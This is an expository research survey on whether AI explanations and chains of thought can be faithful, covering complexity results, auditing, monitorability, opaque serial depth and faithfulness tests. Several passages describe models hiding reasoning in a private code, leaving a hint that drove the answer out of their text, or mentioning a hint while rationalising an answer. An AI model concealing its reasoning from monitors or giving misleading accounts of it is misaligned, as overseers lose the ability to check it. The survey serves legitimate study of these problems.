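Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, such as deciding whether a set is sufficient, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but no known type of short proof works for every set that is sufficient. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, there is no known quick way to check even a correct solution. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for any of these problems, although nobody has proved it.

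Part of the difficulty comes from insisting on the smallest set. For a decision tree, a minimal set is easy to find by testing the features one at a time, as Khan's algorithm does with constraints, so a tree with 50 features needs 50 quick checks. The result may be larger than the smallest set, but many users won't mind. This doesn't solve the problem for multilayer networks, where even one check can be slow.

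General claims are harder to check than claims about one case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) considers sets of features that determine the answer whatever values they take. Checking such a set is coNP-hard even for a perceptron. A feature with a small weight matters only if the other features can bring the total almost exactly to the threshold. Ruling this out requires showing that no selection of the other weights adds up to such a total, and no fast general method for this is known.

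Similar problems arise when researchers look for circuits in a network. Take the simplest possible circuit, one that always outputs 0. It matches the network on every input only if the network never outputs 1. But a network can represent any logical formula, and deciding whether a formula can ever be true is the classic NP-complete problem. Checking a circuit against every input is therefore coNP-hard. (This is a standard type of argument, given here for illustration. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites an analysis of circuit discovery by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham.)

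These results all describe the worst case. A particular trained network may have enough structure to make the search fast, just as its rules may have short descriptions. The results also concern exact guarantees, and checking takes much less computation if an explanation only has to hold nearly always. To test whether a set of features keeps the answer the same at least 99% of the time, one can fix those features and give the others random values. 299 runs have at least a 95% chance of exposing a set that falls short, by the calculation given earlier for random search. This works for a model of any size, but it can easily miss rare exceptions, and someone still has to decide which sets to test.

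### Explanations that users can't check

Even when an explanation is short and easy to produce, its readers may be unable to verify it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied users who don't trust the company that provides their explanations. The users, or an auditor acting for them, collect many decisions with their explanations and look for inconsistencies. When there are many features, a successful audit can need an enormous number of decisions and explanations. Without a successful audit, users can't tell whether the company made the explanations up.

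The main reason is that each explanation may apply only to a small region. Suppose it covers a tenth of the range of every feature. With two features, this is 1% of all cases, so in a group of a few hundred people, many could compare their explanations with someone else's. With ten features, it is one case in ten billion. Almost nobody would be similar enough to anyone else to compare explanations, so a company could invent a different one for each person without contradicting itself.

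If the company lets an auditor run the model on altered inputs, the auditor can check a specific claim in only a few runs. Those runs can show that a stated reason for refusing a loan is false, but they can't show that it is complete. To show completeness, the auditor would have to rule out every other influence, so the number of input combinations matters again.

### Does Gödel's theorem rule out self-explanation?

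Cheng (2026) argues in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that language models can't explain themselves because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system can't fully describe itself.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove. In any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements about numbers have no proof. Such a system can still describe itself, and Gödel's argument relies on this. It encodes formulas and proofs as numbers, so that statements about arithmetic can also be statements about what the system proves. Computer programs can describe themselves too. For example, a program can print its own code.

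A language model is also finite, so if its prompts and outputs have a maximum length, a long enough computation can answer any question about how it responds. A question about one answer may need very little computation. For example, running the model with and without the professor's recommendation shows whether the recommendation changed the answer. Neither run requires the model to prove anything about itself. Testing every combination of 30 factors would take about a billion runs, but that difficulty comes from the amount of computation, not from Gödel's theorem.

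Self-reference does prevent correct prediction in one contrived situation. If a prompt tells a model to predict its answer and then give a different one, any prediction it makes will be wrong as long as it follows the instructions. Someone could still explain the answer correctly afterwards.

Cheng's main argument is instead that a complete set of human-readable rules for a language model would be equivalent to an expert system, a program that follows rules written by people. Expert systems have turned out to be much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist. But this history shows only that the rules people managed to write were too weak. A model's code and weights are also rules, and they reproduce its behaviour exactly. People can't read them mainly because there are so many, so the main obstacle is again the explanation's length.

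Cheng also considers using a larger system to explain a smaller model, but objects that someone would then have to explain the larger system. This would be a problem if we couldn't check the larger system's explanations, but we can check some of them without knowing how the system reached them. For example, if it reports that the smaller model answered B because of the professor, we can delete the professor's recommendation and run the smaller model again.

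## Which of these theorems apply to a chain of thought?

Most of the theorems so far concern scores or rankings computed after the model has answered, so changing a score doesn't change the answer. A chain of thought is text that the model can use as input when it generates its answer, so a theorem about scores may not apply to it.

Text can express things that a list of scores can't. A sentence can state that either the professor's recommendation or the misread 24% was enough for answer B, whereas SHAP gives the same scores to X1 OR X2 as to X1 AND X2. Text can also give a user two options instead of one arrow. So a theorem that relies on how little a list of scores can express doesn't limit a chain of thought that is long enough.

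Writing a chain of thought can also make it true. Suppose that the recommendation and the misreading would each lead the model to B, and that the model works out its answer only from what it has written. If it writes down only the misreading, the answer comes from the misreading at that stage, and correcting the text would change the answer. A feature attribution that named only the misreading, by contrast, would leave out one of the two causes. The two causes are still tied at an earlier stage, where either could have led the model to write that text.

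*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports Levy and others' view that a chain of thought is best seen as an "externalized computational state" rather than as something that communicates information. On this view, the text can be essential to the model's computation and still explain very little to a reader.

### The earlier theorems, one by one

| Earlier result | What it assumes | Does a chain of thought fit? | What someone would have to prove |
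|---|---|---|---|
| A sufficient explanation can't always cite only necessary factors | Several sets of factors are each enough for the answer | Yes for factors in the prompt; for written steps, only if the text contains more than one route | That models often have several routes to one answer |
| Recourse conflicts with continuity (Fokkema and colleagues) | Each input gets one arrow, and arrows change gradually | No, because text can list options or state a rule | That limiting how much the text may change between similar prompts rules out such lists |
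| Necessity conflicts with robustness to every accepted rewording | Accepted rewordings connect texts with opposite content | Yes, if the rater tolerates small changes | That such series exist for the raters people use |
| Complete, linear scores can fail to reveal local behaviour (Bilodeau and colleagues) | Scores sum to the output and add when models add | No | That some demand on text forces models that behave differently to write the same thing |
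| Scores can't give both local effects and outputs (Srinivas and Fleuret) | The explanation has fewer numbers than the local rule | Only if the text is short | A minimum length for describing the local rule |
| The "impossible trinity" (Zhang and colleagues) | One simple function serves every input | No, because each prompt gets its own text | That readers need one simple rule for all prompts |
| No single ranking is faithful to models that disagree (Caraker and colleagues) | One explanation serves several models | No, because each text belongs to one run | That a good explanation must be the same for runs that reason differently |
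| The quadrilemma (Suzuki and Wang) | A reader can calculate the probability of every output | Rarely | A minimum length for explaining how the model reached one answer |
| Smallest sufficient sets are hard to find | The explanation is exact, and the method works for every network | Only if the text claims to give such a set | That looser explanations are hard to find too |

The conflicts between sufficiency and individual necessity, and between necessity and rewording, extend most easily to a chain of thought because their proofs don't involve scores. They lack evidence about real models and raters.

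Part of the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues might also be reusable. They construct two models that behave differently but get the same explanation, so nobody can tell the models apart by reading it. Two language models could also write the same vague chain of thought about the Huhulians when only one of them follows professors. In the proof, completeness and linearity force the two models' scores to coincide, but nothing yet forces the model that follows professors to leave that out of its chain of thought.

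### A bare answer passes three tests

Sufficiency, causal completeness and necessity, as Jia and colleagues define them, are compatible. Two of them are even linked. As the professor example showed, perfect sufficiency entails perfect completeness in this informational sense, and the same formula sets a limit when sufficiency is imperfect:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C) ≤ H(A | C)

If someone who has read the chain of thought has only 0.1 bits of uncertainty left about the answer, then at most 0.1 bits of information about the answer can have bypassed the text. Completeness doesn't entail sufficiency, however. If a model tosses a coin for its answer after writing, H(A | C) is one bit, but the prompt adds nothing to what the text reveals, so I(P; A | C) is zero. (The inequality is about true probabilities. Jia and colleagues estimate the two quantities in different ways, so their measured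 scores don't have to obey it.)

Now suppose the model's entire chain of thought is "The answer is B", and it then copies the B. This text explains nothing about how the model arrived at B, but it is sufficient, because anyone who reads it knows the answer. It is complete by the formula, because the prompt can't add any information about the answer. It is also necessary, because if an editor changes the text to "The answer is D", the model copies D. And it survives paraphrase, since "B is correct" leads to the same answer.

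No impossibility theorem can follow from these three properties alone, because a bare answer trivially satisfies all of them. A theorem must also require the text to show how the model reached the answer.

That demand is hard to state precisely. Zaman and Srivastava write that an ideal chain of thought, both complete and faithful, would mirror the decision process one-to-one. In practice they require only enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the prediction, which a bare answer provides. They acknowledge that a text can pass this test without mentioning a hint. *Position* treats faithful self-description as consistency between what a model writes about itself and what it does on other inputs. A bare answer contains no claims about other inputs, so it can't be inconsistent in this way, and the demand must also require the text to say enough. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026),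 in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. They also proved that this condition isn't sufficient, and even a text that merely quotes the output meets it.

### Computing the answer from the text alone

Some systems guarantee that the answer comes from the text. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu et al., 2023), a language model translates the question into a mixture of ordinary language and code, and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. The code can be in languages such as Python, Datalog (for logical queries) and PDDL (for planning problems), according to the project page on the DebugML website.

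For the Huhulian question, the model might write a short Python program that sets the share of owners to 0.30, multiplies it by 0.24 and prints 0.072. The Python interpreter receives only the program, so the professor can't influence the answer except through the program. Anyone can rerun the program, or change a number and see how the answer changes. This secures the step from C to A better than any test of an ordinary chain of thought could.

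It does not help with the step from P to C. Given the professor's hint, the model might write a program that sets the share of all Huhulians with at least four televisions to 0.24 and prints it. The interpreter would faithfully print 0.24, and nobody could tell from the program that the line came from the professor's hint. The sentences in ordinary language don't reliably show where the line came from either. If they are comments in the code, the interpreter skips them, so their content has no effect on the answer.

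*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic puzzles, promises faithful reasoning only if the model has correctly formulated the problem in symbols. This seems to conflate correctness with faithfulness. The solver derives the answer from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong, so the code is still an accurate account of that derivation. But the code doesn't show why the model chose that formulation, even when it is correct.

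Translation is also where these systems tend to fail. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), small translation errors can severely affect the results, and lost information can make a problem unsolvable. One remedy the paper describes is to translate the question several times and take a majority vote among the answers. But the majority may then not depend on any single translation, just as a 7–4 majority doesn't depend on any single supporter, and showing a user only one translation would leave out the others.

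Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, kept ordinary language and used the same model for both stages. The model reads the question and writes a chain of thought, then has to answer from that text with the question removed. After training, it got 57.1% of a set of school mathematics problems right, compared with 63.3% for a version that still had access to the question and 19.6% before training. On a set of science questions, removing the question did not lower accuracy (79.9% without it, 78.6% with it).

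Viteri and colleagues say they are aiming for informativeness over full faithfulness, and they acknowledge that a model could in principle work out the answer first and store it in the text. They think this is unlikely because training penalised text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, and because a hard problem takes more computation than the model can do while reading the question. They also found that the chains of thought helped other models to answer, including GPT-2, an old model too weak to decode a sophisticated cipher. This is good evidence against a secret code, but not against the model simply writing its answer in the text, since GPT-2 could read that too.

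### What a model has to write down

On some problems, a model can't work out the answer without first writing intermediate steps. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, produces each token (a word or part of a word) by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. It can do many operations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence. To do more in sequence, it has to write a token and read it back.

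Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much writing intermediate steps expands what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the prompt.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a limited class called TC⁰, which includes counting and sorting |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more, though they found no concrete problem where it helps |
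| About n | Any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the prompt once |
| Up to some fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the third and fourth rows assume idealised attention and a small change to the usual architecture. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The claim that writing out a chain of thought adds new abilities also depends on unproved but widely believed conjectures in complexity theory.

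The last row lets one earlier result apply to a chain of thought. If finding a smallest sufficient set for a multilayer network takes more than polynomial time, as most computer scientists believe, then no transformer that writes a polynomial number of tokens can find one for every network described in its prompt. (This inference combines published results and isn't taken from a paper.) A model might still be able to explain its own answers, because its own network is fixed and training might have taught it useful facts about that network.

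In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what an already trained model can do without the content of its chain of thought. They defined a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth computation can reach. They proved that if we replace the chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. They also proved that no fixed-depth computation can produce, even approximately, the chains of thought of a model that beats the ceiling. The more a model exceeds the ceiling, the more its text must differ from anything such a computation could produce.

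Their main test case amounts to tracking five cards on a table. Each instruction rearranges the cards in one of 60 permitted ways, and the model has to name the final arrangement. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate arrangement were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models that wrote down only some of the intermediate arrangements did no better than guessing.

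The theory behind this example also relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem in a slightly larger class called NC¹. For transformers that store each number with a fixed precision, He and colleagues give a version that needs no conjecture, using the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

These results make the bare answer less of a threat, because a model that immediately wrote "The answer is B" would have done only a fixed number of passes and would be guessing on the card task. But He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the text to be faithful or readable. For example, a model could use 60 new symbols in place of the usual names for the arrangements. Its calculation and accuracy would be the same, but a reader without the key couldn't understand the text.

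The theorems also place little constraint on what a model writes about hints. A model can notice that the professor recommends B and copy that answer in a single forward pass, so nothing requires it to mention the professor in its chain of thought. The case for trusting a chain of thought is stronger when the model needs it to perform well, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes findings that reasoning tends to be faithful in such cases.

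*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can compute without writing anything. The measure is the longest sequence of basic operations, such as additions and multiplications, between two points that a person can interpret. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest, though a model may use far fewer.

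The figures depend on people being able to interpret every token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability has no precise technical definition yet. They suggest either testing whether the text lets someone answer questions about the model's reasoning, or checking whether training encouraged the text to resemble human writing. If the tokens didn't count as interpretable, the uninterrupted stretch of computation would span the whole chain of thought. For the smallest Gemma model and a text of 1,000 tokens, the limit would rise from under 4,500 operations to about 4.4 million, by a rough calculation.

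*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* proposes a standard for what should count as an interpretable point. Developers can apply it before training because it depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment. By design, ordinary later training doesn't change the result. This makes the standard convenient for comparing architectures, but the result would probably also stay the same if reinforcement learning gradually turned the text into a private code.

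Tests on finished models have limits too. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studied a model that refines whole blocks of text over several rounds. Monitors could infer its behaviour about as well as an ordinary Gemma model's, but the researchers still suspected some of its reasoning wasn't transparent.

### Two definitions come apart in a small model

A model may write down a correct intermediate result and then not use it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using three-layer transformers trained only on arithmetic. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. In one example, the prompt is 2 × 9 − 19, the written step is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96.

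One study compared two definitions of faithful reasoning. The consistency definition requires both the written step and the answer to be correct. The intervention definition also requires the model to take its answer from the written step when someone alters that step. If someone changes 18 − 19 to 20 − 19, a model that reasons step by step answers 1, while a model that skips the step and works from the prompt still answers 96.

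A model that passes the intervention test also passes the consistency test, but the reverse is not always true. For example, if the training examples contain no errors, a model that ignores its written step and calculates everything from the prompt will produce perfect-looking chains every time. The consistency definition also tests soundness more than faithfulness because it counts every mistake as unfaithful, a problem that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. A model that misread the prompt and accurately wrote down its wrong calculation would fail.

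Models trained on error-free examples could have learned either method, but they learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues think this is because one operation is easier to learn than two. They then added noise by replacing some numbers in the prompts or the written steps with random ones, leaving the final answers unchanged. The models still reasoned step by step until the noise in the steps passed a threshold, after which failures rose sharply on both definitions. This makes sense because a model can predict the answer better from the prompt than from a written step that is often wrong.

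With errors in 1% of the prompts and 10% of the steps, a model first relied on the written step, then used both the step and the prompt, and finally ignored the step. In the middle phase, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the step and the prompt disagreed. When errors were equally common in the prompts and the steps, training ended in this phase.

The mixed phase shows a weakness in the usual test of necessity, which checks only whether altering a step changes the answer. In this phase the answer usually does change, so the text matters. But the new answer doesn't follow from the altered step, because the model has detected a conflict and its answer is a guess. To show that an answer follows from the text, a test has to check what the answer changes to.

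Wang and colleagues infer that long training on imperfect examples may make reasoning less faithful. Their models are tiny and were trained without reinforcement learning, which developers of large reasoning models use heavily, so this is only a hypothesis about those larger models.

### The nearest direct theorem

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a proof that a chain of thought cannot have all the properties usually wanted of it. The closest result, in *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), concerns faithfulness tests that make a fixed set of changes to the prompt or the chain of thought and record the model's answers. Suppose one model's answer depends on its chain of thought in the way the text describes, while another model's chain of thought has no effect on its answer. If both models respond identically to every change in the set, no test based only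 on these responses can tell them apart.

The proof takes one line, since a test that receives the same data from two models must return the same verdict on both. The result applies only if a model that uses its text and one that ignores it can produce the same data, which depends on the changes the test can make. Suppose the test deletes one sentence at a time. A model that writes its calculation twice and can use either copy keeps its answer after every deletion, as does a model that ignores its text, so the test can't separate them. Deleting both copies at once would separate them. If the test can replace the text with any other text, no such pair exists, because a model that uses its text must change its answer after some replacement and a model that ignores it never does.

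The theorem therefore limits what a particular test can establish, not how faithful a chain of thought can be. The first model's text might be an excellent explanation even though the test can't confirm it. Mohammad and colleagues recommend using a wider set of changes or looking at the model's internal states.

### A candidate theorem

A theorem like the fairness results would need precise demands, an identity that connects them and a list of exceptions. One candidate, which does not come from a paper, follows from standard facts about entropy.

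Let R be the route to the answer, meaning whatever a full account of how the model got there would have to specify. Let M be the meaning of the chain of thought, so that all rewordings of a text have the same M, and let m be the number of different meanings that fit within a length limit. There are three demands:

- Sufficiency: H(A | M) = 0, so the meaning of the text determines the answer.
- Disclosure: H(R | A, M) = 0, so someone who knows the answer and the meaning of the text can tell which route the model took.
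- Brevity and paraphrase robustness: the text must convey everything through one of the m meanings, and not through its choice of words.

The identity is

H(A | M) + H(R | A, M) = H(A) + H(R | A) − I(A, R; M)

The left side adds up the failures of sufficiency and disclosure. The right side is the total information in the answer and the route, minus the part that the text conveys. A choice among m meanings can convey at most log₂ m bits, so

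H(A | M) + H(R | A, M) ≥ H(A) + H(R | A) − log₂ m

Suppose a model answers B half of the time and D the other half. It always reaches D by multiplying, but it reaches B through the professor in half of the B cases and through the misreading in the other half. The answer carries one bit, and the route adds half a bit on average. If the model can write only "The answer is B" or "The answer is D", m is 2 and the text conveys at most one bit, so the failures must total at least half a bit. Bare answers reach that minimum, because they achieve perfect sufficiency and leave half a bit about the route undisclosed. A third permitted meaning would remove the conflict, because the text could then show which route led to B.

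Sufficiency and disclosure can both be perfect if and only if each possible pair of answer and route can have its own meaning, which requires at least as many meanings as pairs. Unlimited length is therefore an exception, since it allows unlimited meanings. Another is when each answer has only one route and the text has room to state the answer, because the answer then reveals the route.

| Part of the argument | Status |
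|---|---|
| The identity, the inequality and the list of exceptions | Proved |
| A language model's route has one correct description | Conjectured |
| That description needs more room than a readable text has | Conjectured, and false if the text only has to name a few influences |
| Models can write a text that meets the demands when there is room | Unknown |

The first conjecture is doubtful because even the tiny XOR network had many mechanisms that fitted equally well. Researchers could define R as the kind of causal abstraction Barez and colleagues ask for, which keeps only the important causes, but they would then have to decide which causes are important.

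The second conjecture depends on how much the text has to disclose. By the earlier count, a 300-word text has ample room to list which of 12 factors mattered, but may not have room for the rule that combines them. If every possible rule is equally likely, the two failures would total at least 1,096 bits (the 4,096 needed to specify the rule minus the 3,000 the text can hold). If the model's actual rules have short descriptions, this conflict disappears too.

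Paraphrase robustness can make the limit much tighter. If a rater accepts rewordings so loosely that a series of them can turn any text into any other, all texts count as having the same meaning. Then m is 1, log₂ m is zero, and a chain of thought of any length conveys no information.

With a sensible rater, though, a longer text always removes the conflict, whereas no amount of extra writing would reconcile calibration with equal error rates. A conflict remains at every length only if we add another demand, such as that deleting any one of the stated routes changes the answer. If the model had two routes and each was enough by itself, disclosure would require the text to state both, but deleting either would leave the other in place and the answer unchanged, so the demands contradict each other. This is proved, again with an exception for a single route. But the added demand brings back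 the test that changes one thing at a time, which already gives the wrong result for the lightning and the match, so researchers have good reason to drop that demand instead of accepting the impossibility.

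## Do tests of faithfulness trade off against each other in practice?

Real models might have conflicts that nobody has proved. One way to look for them is to train a model to do better on one test of faithfulness and see how its scores on the others change. Researchers who tried this found that training for sensitivity to mistakes often made models less robust to rewording. But the tests are unreliable, so a trade-off between two scores is weak evidence of a conflict between the properties the tests are meant to measure.

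### The standard tests

The first four tests in the table come from Lanham and colleagues. The fifth goes back to work by Turpin and others, also from 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, Turpin's group compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. That feature affected the answer but never appeared in the chain of thought.

| Test | What the researchers do | Result expected of a faithful text |
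|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain of thought short and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
| Planted mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace the whole text with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Hint acknowledgement | Add a hint that changes the answer | The text mentions the hint |

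Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out a particular failure. They used early answering and planted mistakes to look for post-hoc reasoning, paraphrasing to look for information hidden in the choice of words, and filler tokens to check whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows. They didn't consider any single test conclusive. They also pointed out that nobody can tell how much weight each test deserves without knowing how the model really reasons.

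Some details of the method affect what the tests can show. The researchers reworded only the beginning of each text because the last steps almost always state the answer, so rewording them would trivially lead to the same answer. Another language model wrote the planted mistakes. It produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may have tested very little.

The first two tests largely agreed. Cutting the text changed the answer in about 44% of cases on algebra problems but only 2% on the easiest science questions, averaged over the places where the researchers cut it. Planting mistakes changed the answer in 52% and 7% of cases, respectively, and the eight tasks ranked in nearly the same order on both tests.

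### Training for one test at a time

Sun, Wang and colleagues present FaithMATE, a method for training models to score higher on a chosen faithfulness test, in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. They used three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on school science and LogiQA on logic. For each question, a model wrote 40 chains of thought, which the researchers scored with the chosen test. They trained the model to imitate the highest-scoring chain in half of the runs, and to prefer that chain to the lowest-scoring one in the other half.

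They then measured the results with six tests. Four were Lanham's, scored by how much the probability of the original answer changed. The fifth uses SHAP to check whether the same parts of the prompt influence the chain of thought and the answer. The sixth makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one step at a time and checks whether the answer changes. The SHAP test takes about five minutes per example, which was too slow for choosing training texts, so they trained only for the other five. Those five tests, three models, two datasets and two training methods gave 60 runs.

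Many of the gains on one test carried over to others. Training a model for one of Lanham's tests improved its score on another of the four in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training for Lanham's tests improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 runs, and training for unlearning improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons.

The exception, mentioned earlier, was that training for planted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 runs. These included all six on OpenBookQA. The training didn't always raise the mistake score either, so the table counts what happened to both. (The counts come from the paper's tables of results.)

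| After training for planted mistakes | OpenBookQA | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake score rose, paraphrase score fell | 5 | 2 |
| Both rose | 0 | 2 |
| Mistake score fell, paraphrase score rose | 0 | 2 |
| Both fell | 1 | 0 |

The two scores moved in opposite directions in nine of the 12 runs, which suggests some tension. But most of the falls in the paraphrase score were small. In five of the six OpenBookQA runs, the shift in the answer's probability caused by rewording grew by less than two percentage points, and in the sixth it grew by almost six. One of the two falls on LogiQA was 0.004, with a confidence interval from −0.026 to +0.035, so that score may not have fallen.

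By contrast, training for paraphrase robustness raised the paraphrase score in all 12 runs and the mistake score in seven of them. With the method that used both a good and a bad example, both scores rose in five of six runs, although one of those rises was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrase test rewards invariance, or keeping the same answer when the meaning stays the same, while Lanham's other three tests reward sensitivity to changes. In their view, invariance is the more basic ability and supports sensitivity, but training for sensitivity can damage invariance.

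The planted mistakes suggest a simpler mechanism, because a language model made them by replacing one word with its opposite so that the text no longer made sense. A model trained on these mistakes could score better by learning to react to any unfamiliar wording, without getting better at recognising a change of meaning. It would then also react to harmless paraphrases. If this is what happened, training on both mistakes and paraphrases should help, as it did in the BERT experiment with synonyms and antonyms.

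The two properties are compatible when content and wording can be separated, as in the Python program for the Huhulian question. If we rename its variables, the interpreter still prints 0.072, but if we change 0.24 to 0.20, it prints 0.06. This system passes both tests perfectly, so no theorem can show that the two properties always exclude each other. In ordinary language, a long series of accepted rewordings could still create a conflict, but FaithMATE didn't test for this because it reworded each text only once.

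A trade-off seen after training is a result for one method and one model, and a different method or a larger model might improve both scores. Sun and colleagues found some evidence of this by merging pairs of trained models, adding together the changes training had made to their weights. For Llama on OpenBookQA, merging the early-answering and planted-mistake models raised the mistake score from 0.10 to 0.33, while the paraphrase score, which is best at zero, moved only from −0.022 to −0.025. Merging the planted-mistake and filler-token models, however, took the paraphrase score to −0.060, and even merges that included the model trained for paraphrasing scored worse on that test than the original model.

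### When measures of the same property disagree

A conflict between properties can't explain why two measures of the same property give opposite results. Jia and colleagues found such a case when they compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on hard science questions, using only examples where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By that standard, Qwen was faithful 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek 54.3%.

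One of their measures of necessity hides the chain of thought from the model as it answers and records how far the probabilities of the answers move. The probabilities moved less for Qwen, which put the two models in the wrong order. Another measure, which ranked them correctly, calculates how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token, then takes the chain of thought's share of the total response.

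Jia and colleagues conclude that the first measure is biased, and redundancy may be part of the reason. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says B, so the answer is B." If we hide this text, the model can still read the professor's recommendation in the prompt and answer B again. The measure would then count the text as unnecessary even though it gave the real reason. The same problem arises when a model corrects a mistake planted in its reasoning.

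They also tried to make chains of thought more faithful by changing how models are trained. One method prevents the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during weight updates, which encourages the model to put what it needs into the text. The training tasks included arithmetic with a hint from a Stanford professor and repairing faulty code. Across these tasks, their methods increased measured reliance on the chain of thought and made shortcuts more visible in the text. Necessity and disclosure can therefore improve together, at least on these measures.

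Measures of hint acknowledgement can disagree just as badly. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought from 12 models, all from cases where a hint had changed the answer. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" and rated 74.4% of the texts as faithful. The second added a vote by three language models on the texts without such phrases, which raised the share to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and rated 69.7% as faithful.

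Young measured the agreement between the second and third classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.42 for hints that exposed a grading function down to 0.06 for hints that gave someone's opinion. For the opinion hints, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the texts. But one accepted 97.3% of them and the other 53.9%, so chance alone would produce agreement on 53.7%:

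κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Sonnet and the second classifier disagreed on 885 texts. Sonnet accepted two of them, and the second classifier accepted the other 883. Young attributes this to the first two classifiers mostly checking for a mention of the hint, whereas Sonnet checks for signs that the answer depended on it. For example, a model could mention the hint but deny its influence by writing, "The professor suggests B, but I'll work it out myself," and then rationalising B.

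The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. With the second classifier, Qwen3.5-27B ranked first and OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth, 27 percentage points behind. With Sonnet, OLMo ranked third and Qwen ranked seventh, 13 points behind OLMo. The 35-point gap that Jia and colleagues used to check their measures might therefore also depend on the choice of judges, although they used four.

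Even the choice of scale can reverse a result. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied Lanham's tests to several languages to see whether faithfulness depends on how well resourced a language is. For early answering on knowledge questions, the estimated trend was positive when the paper measured changes in probability and negative when it measured changes in log probability.

### Counterfactuals that are valid or minimal

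Self-generated counterfactuals, a model's own statements of what would have changed its answer, look like a clearer case of two demands in conflict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to make predictions, such as whether a house would sell for over $1.5 million, and then to alter the description so that they would have given the opposite answer. An alteration is valid if the model gives the opposite answer when it sees the new description in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have changed the answer.

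When not told to keep the changes small, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals but changed far too much. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals every time on all three datasets. But when asked to describe a house it would price above the threshold, it chose the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. Anyone could guess that such a house would be expensive, so this explanation reveals little about how o3 decides.

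When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models tended to change too little. On an income dataset, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of the answers were the smallest valid change, up from 2.9% without the instruction.

A counterfactual can still be both valid and minimal. Mayne and colleagues limited each dataset to between 1,600 and 1,936 possible descriptions and ran the models on every one. If any description gets the opposite answer, the closest such description is both valid and minimal, and a search will find it. The models failed because they couldn't predict their own behaviour well enough. Random variation in their answers doesn't explain the failures, since 91.4% of one model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question.

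### How well do the tests detect unfaithfulness?

A trade-off between two tests is informative only if both measure faithfulness. According to *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), there is still no gold-standard metric for faithfulness, but researchers have found three partial workarounds.

The first approach is to edit the facts stored in a model. For example, Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, might edit one copy of a model to store Berlin as the capital of France and another to store London. Both copies output that Paris isn't the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher.

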